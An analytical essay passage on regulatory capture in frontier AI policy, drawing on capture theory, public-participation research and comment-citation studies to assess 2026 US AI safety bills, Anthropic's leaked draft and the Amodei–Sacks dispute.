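Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to prevent capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They began with a regulator and a company that deal with each other for years. Both do better when the company obeys in good faith and the regulator is flexible about details than when the company evades the rules and the regulator sues. Each has a reason to cooperate because they expect to meet again. But the same relationship makes it easy for the regulator to overlook real violations in return for a future job, political support or a quiet life.

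They would therefore add a public interest group to the relationship between the regulator and the company. The group would have the right to see all the information the regulator has, to take part when the other two negotiate a deal, and to take the company to court just as the regulator can. It could still act against a company that had won over the regulator.

An example with invented numbers shows why all three rights matter. Suppose a lab would save $10 million by skipping a safety test, but would have to spend $2 million keeping officials friendly enough to ignore the omission. If nobody else is watching, the lab gains $8 million. If a group can discover the deal, that gain shrinks by the lab's expected loss, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the cost of being caught.

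| Situation | Chance of discovery | Cost to the lab if caught | Lab's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group takes part | 0% | – | $8 million |
| The group has all three rights | 50% | $20 million | –$2 million |
| The group can't see internal documents | 10% | $20 million | $6 million |
| The group can complain publicly but not sue | 50% | $3 million | $6.5 million |
| The lab wins the group over for $3 million | 0% | – | $5 million |

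Capture is worth attempting in every case except the second. Most of the temptation remains if participants have a seat but can't see the documents, or can see the documents but have no power to act on them.

The last row is the scheme's obvious weakness, since a company can flatter or fund a campaign group just as it can an official. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could expose a docile one and replace it. This works only if rivals have enough money and expertise to do so.

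The scheme can also fail if the group is too zealous. If it sues over every harmless departure from the rules, the company gains nothing by cooperating and will return to fighting. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that some deals resembling capture are good for the public, such as when an official lets a company ignore a pointless requirement. A group that blocked those deals would do harm.

Campaigners had much less than this in the AI talks. Amba Kak was in the room at Bletchley when companies promised to cooperate on testing, but no account suggests she had seen the labs' safety data or could sue a lab that broke its promise. Giving a group full information would be risky in this industry, because a regulator's files might describe how a lab protects its model weights. A government would probably have to give a few of the group's staff security clearance, which would make it hard for other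 groups to check whether those staff were doing their job.

### Consultation as cover

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, was suspicious of arrangements that stop short of sharing power. Her *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks participation in American housing and anti-poverty programmes on eight rungs. She did not count the lowest two (manipulation and therapy) as participation. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) "tokenism", and thought citizens had real power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

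The White House listening sessions of 2023 belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation at best, because guests could speak but had no assurance that anyone would act on what they said. The thousand participants in the European code were one rung higher, on placation, where citizens advise and the powerful keep the right to decide. Arnstein's reasoning about tokenism applies to the code because the chairs could reject any comment without giving a reason, although the word seems too harsh for a process that published three drafts.

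She charged that participation of this kind helps the people in power, who can claim that they considered every side. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 American federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a public comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. This can be cover, but an agency that explains why it rejected a bad idea is also doing what it should.

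A low rate of changes is therefore weak evidence that a consultation was a sham. Better evidence is that officials had already decided before they asked, that the people they consulted could not read a draft, or that nobody explained the decision afterwards. As far as outsiders know, the people consulted in the White House sessions could not read a draft.

The ladder is also a poor guide to which rung is best. Few people would want a citizens' group to decide alone how well a model must perform in biology before it counts as dangerous. Arnstein called her scheme a simplification and noted that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc.

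### What researchers have measured

In 17 interviews by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), experts mentioned agenda-setting most often as a way the AI industry gains influence. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy, meaning lobbying and similar efforts to persuade, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference towards high-status companies. These are counts of what experts brought up, so they don't show which method works best.

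The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. These fears are more surprising to anyone who has read Stigler, because the companies he described want rules that keep competitors out, while those the experts described would often prefer not to be regulated.

In *Assessing Consensus* (1997), Cary Coglianese studied negotiated rule-making, a method close to what many campaigners want. An American agency invites representatives of everyone affected to agree on a draft, which the agency then publishes for comment. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits. Coglianese looked at the 35 rules that agencies had finished this way and examined those of the Environmental Protection Agency most closely. Its negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, compared with 3 years for its significant rules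 in general. Opponents had challenged six of its twelve negotiated rules (50%) in court, compared with 26% of its significant rules overall.

Twelve rules are a small sample, and agencies choose which rules to negotiate, so the higher rate doesn't prove that negotiation causes lawsuits. Philip Harter, who helped devise the method, replied that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the talks and treated minor lawsuits like serious ones. Even so, the figures cast doubt on the hope that everyone who helps write a rule will accept it. Coglianese suggested that negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who was invited and what the agreement meant.

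*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 ordinary comments on about 30 rules from four federal agencies between 1994 and 2001, coding each comment by what the commenter wanted. More than half came from business. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters asked for, and the effect was larger where business sent a greater share of the comments. The study found no similar effect for other groups. However, the rules were mostly obscure and drew few comments, while a rule on frontier AI would attract much more attention. According to Tran and colleagues, newer computer comparisons of large numbers of comments with final rules have found weak associations at best.

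For their own study on AI, published in November 2026, they collected comments on 40 requests from ten federal agencies and used language models to extract the sources that commenters cited. After removing short attachments, duplicates and files without readable text, they had 2,664 comments, 709 of them from business.

Tran and colleagues found that comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as company comments of equal length. University commenters cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did, and only individuals cited fewer sources than companies. This is the opposite of what one theory of capture predicts, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did, so some firms may leave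 the detailed arguments to their associations.

Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. They write that business commenters "most often refer to their own research", but their figures contradict this. Of the research papers that companies cited, 16% had an author at the company, compared with 40% for universities. Companies were distinctive in a narrower way, because 64% of the papers they cited by their own staff had not yet been peer reviewed.

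This is good news for campaigners who doubt that they can match the companies' expertise in writing. Tran and colleagues also cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But counting citations doesn't measure influence, and companies can also reach officials through lobbying, testimony and the press. The study also doesn't cover ordinary people well, because Tran and colleagues discarded 10,452 comments for being too short, and about 80% of those came from individuals.

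### Four texts before Congress

The three proposals in Congress had a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December. Anthropic's leaked draft differs from all three. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) had criticised that draft in October.

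| Text | Who examines the models | How the government could stop one | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | It could block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release | Stronger ones survive |
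| Anthropic's draft, as leaked | Evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The draft overrides them |

The sponsors of FRONTIER and SAFE AI published early versions while the texts could still change. FRONTIER began as a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as a bill that would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in force. It isn't clear how much the critics contributed to this change, since Democrats had also won control of Congress in the meantime. The sponsors of SAFE AI released an outline on 19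 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

Anthropic showed its draft AI safety bill to only a few congressional offices. Politico published it on 16 October, and critics found specific faults over the weekend. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price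 point". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, noticed that a court would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from releasing it.

Within days Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough". This is one of the clearest cases in the dispute of outsiders affecting a company's text, and it happened because somebody leaked the bill. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was fixing details without understanding what was wrong with the bill as a whole.

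The bills differ in how much drafting they would leave for later. Under SAFE AI, officials would write safety standards that models have to meet. American agencies generally have to publish drafts of such rules and consider comments, so unions and small firms would normally get another chance to influence the terms. Anthropic's draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

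The choice of evaluator also matters, because a general duty to be safe has little effect until somebody turns it into tests. In an endorsement of FRONTIER published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, argued that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology but "a competitive market of independent verifiers" can. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar proposal, noted that government assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry because there are only about five frontier labs. Bullock's warning about cheap audits supports the Institute's view. A market of verifiers would work better if the government licensed them and the labs could not choose their own, though a regulator could still be captured.

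The slowness of legislation is still a drawback. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Meanwhile, the White House's "SI Force" had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues reported.

### Amodei, Sacks and the word "capture"

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, limits on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under one of his proposals, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The government could also block risky training. These proposals were considerably stronger than the bill his company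 had circulated a few weeks earlier.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. His complaint about the leaked bill in October had been more specific. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. He wrote on X that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier.

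People who want much more regulation than Sacks does also accuse the labs of regulatory capture. Noah (2026), writing from the left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that Trump was foolish to think no regulation was needed, but that Congress should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hashim thought the leaked bill showed Anthropic's business interests winning out over its concern for safety. He complained that the bill was too weak, while Sacks objected that it covered too many companies.

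In 2023, Platformer argued that the industry was being regulated gently and on its own terms, while startups' investors thought the rules were too heavy for small firms. Both can call the result regulatory capture, but they need different evidence to show it.

To support his charge, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic's proposals burden competitors more than Anthropic, that the company wanted this effect, and that the public would be worse off with the law than without it. The low threshold in the leaked bill is some evidence for the first point, because some startups can afford to train a model that crosses it. But a threshold only determines who is covered, and the burden also depends on what the law requires. A startup might give up if it had to pay for a full team of evaluators, but would hardly notice having to file one report a year.

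The waiting period is evidence against him. It would restrain a lab with a much stronger model, and competitors could use those 60 to 90 days to catch up. A company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. But a leading lab might gain from government control over the whole industry's pace, particularly if it helped to define that pace. Congress could demand any emails in which Anthropic's staff discussed how a clause would affect smaller rivals, which would be better evidence than either man's essays and posts.

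Hashim and Calvin need to show that Anthropic made the rules weaker than the public interest requires. FRONTIER was already public when Anthropic circulated its draft, which gives them a useful comparison. The draft dropped FRONTIER's licensing requirements for evaluators and made it harder to block a model, though Hashim acknowledged that its provisions on security and on automated AI research were better. Anthropic clearly wrote the draft, but its motive is in doubt, since the government had forced two of its models off the market in June and the company might sincerely fear arbitrary officials. Congress also hasn't passed the bill, so at most the critics have found an attempt at capture. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, which would be odd if the company had captured the legislature.

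Noah's version would require evidence about the process, such as clauses that moved unchanged from a lab's draft into a bill, or alternatives that legislators never considered because the labs had set the agenda. Comparing the texts would be an easy first step, but it would not be enough by itself, because a legislator may copy a company's clause after deciding it is the best available.

Sacks's own position deserves the same scrutiny. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported that in September he said safety was up to the developers and that fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to keep companies in check. If companies had lobbied for this approach and it left the public less safe,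 that would be the corrosive kind of capture that most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared. But liability can be a serious burden on companies when the law offers no easy exemptions, and the Institute for Security and Technology thought it would give other safety duties their force. SAFE AI, the strongest of the three proposals, would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
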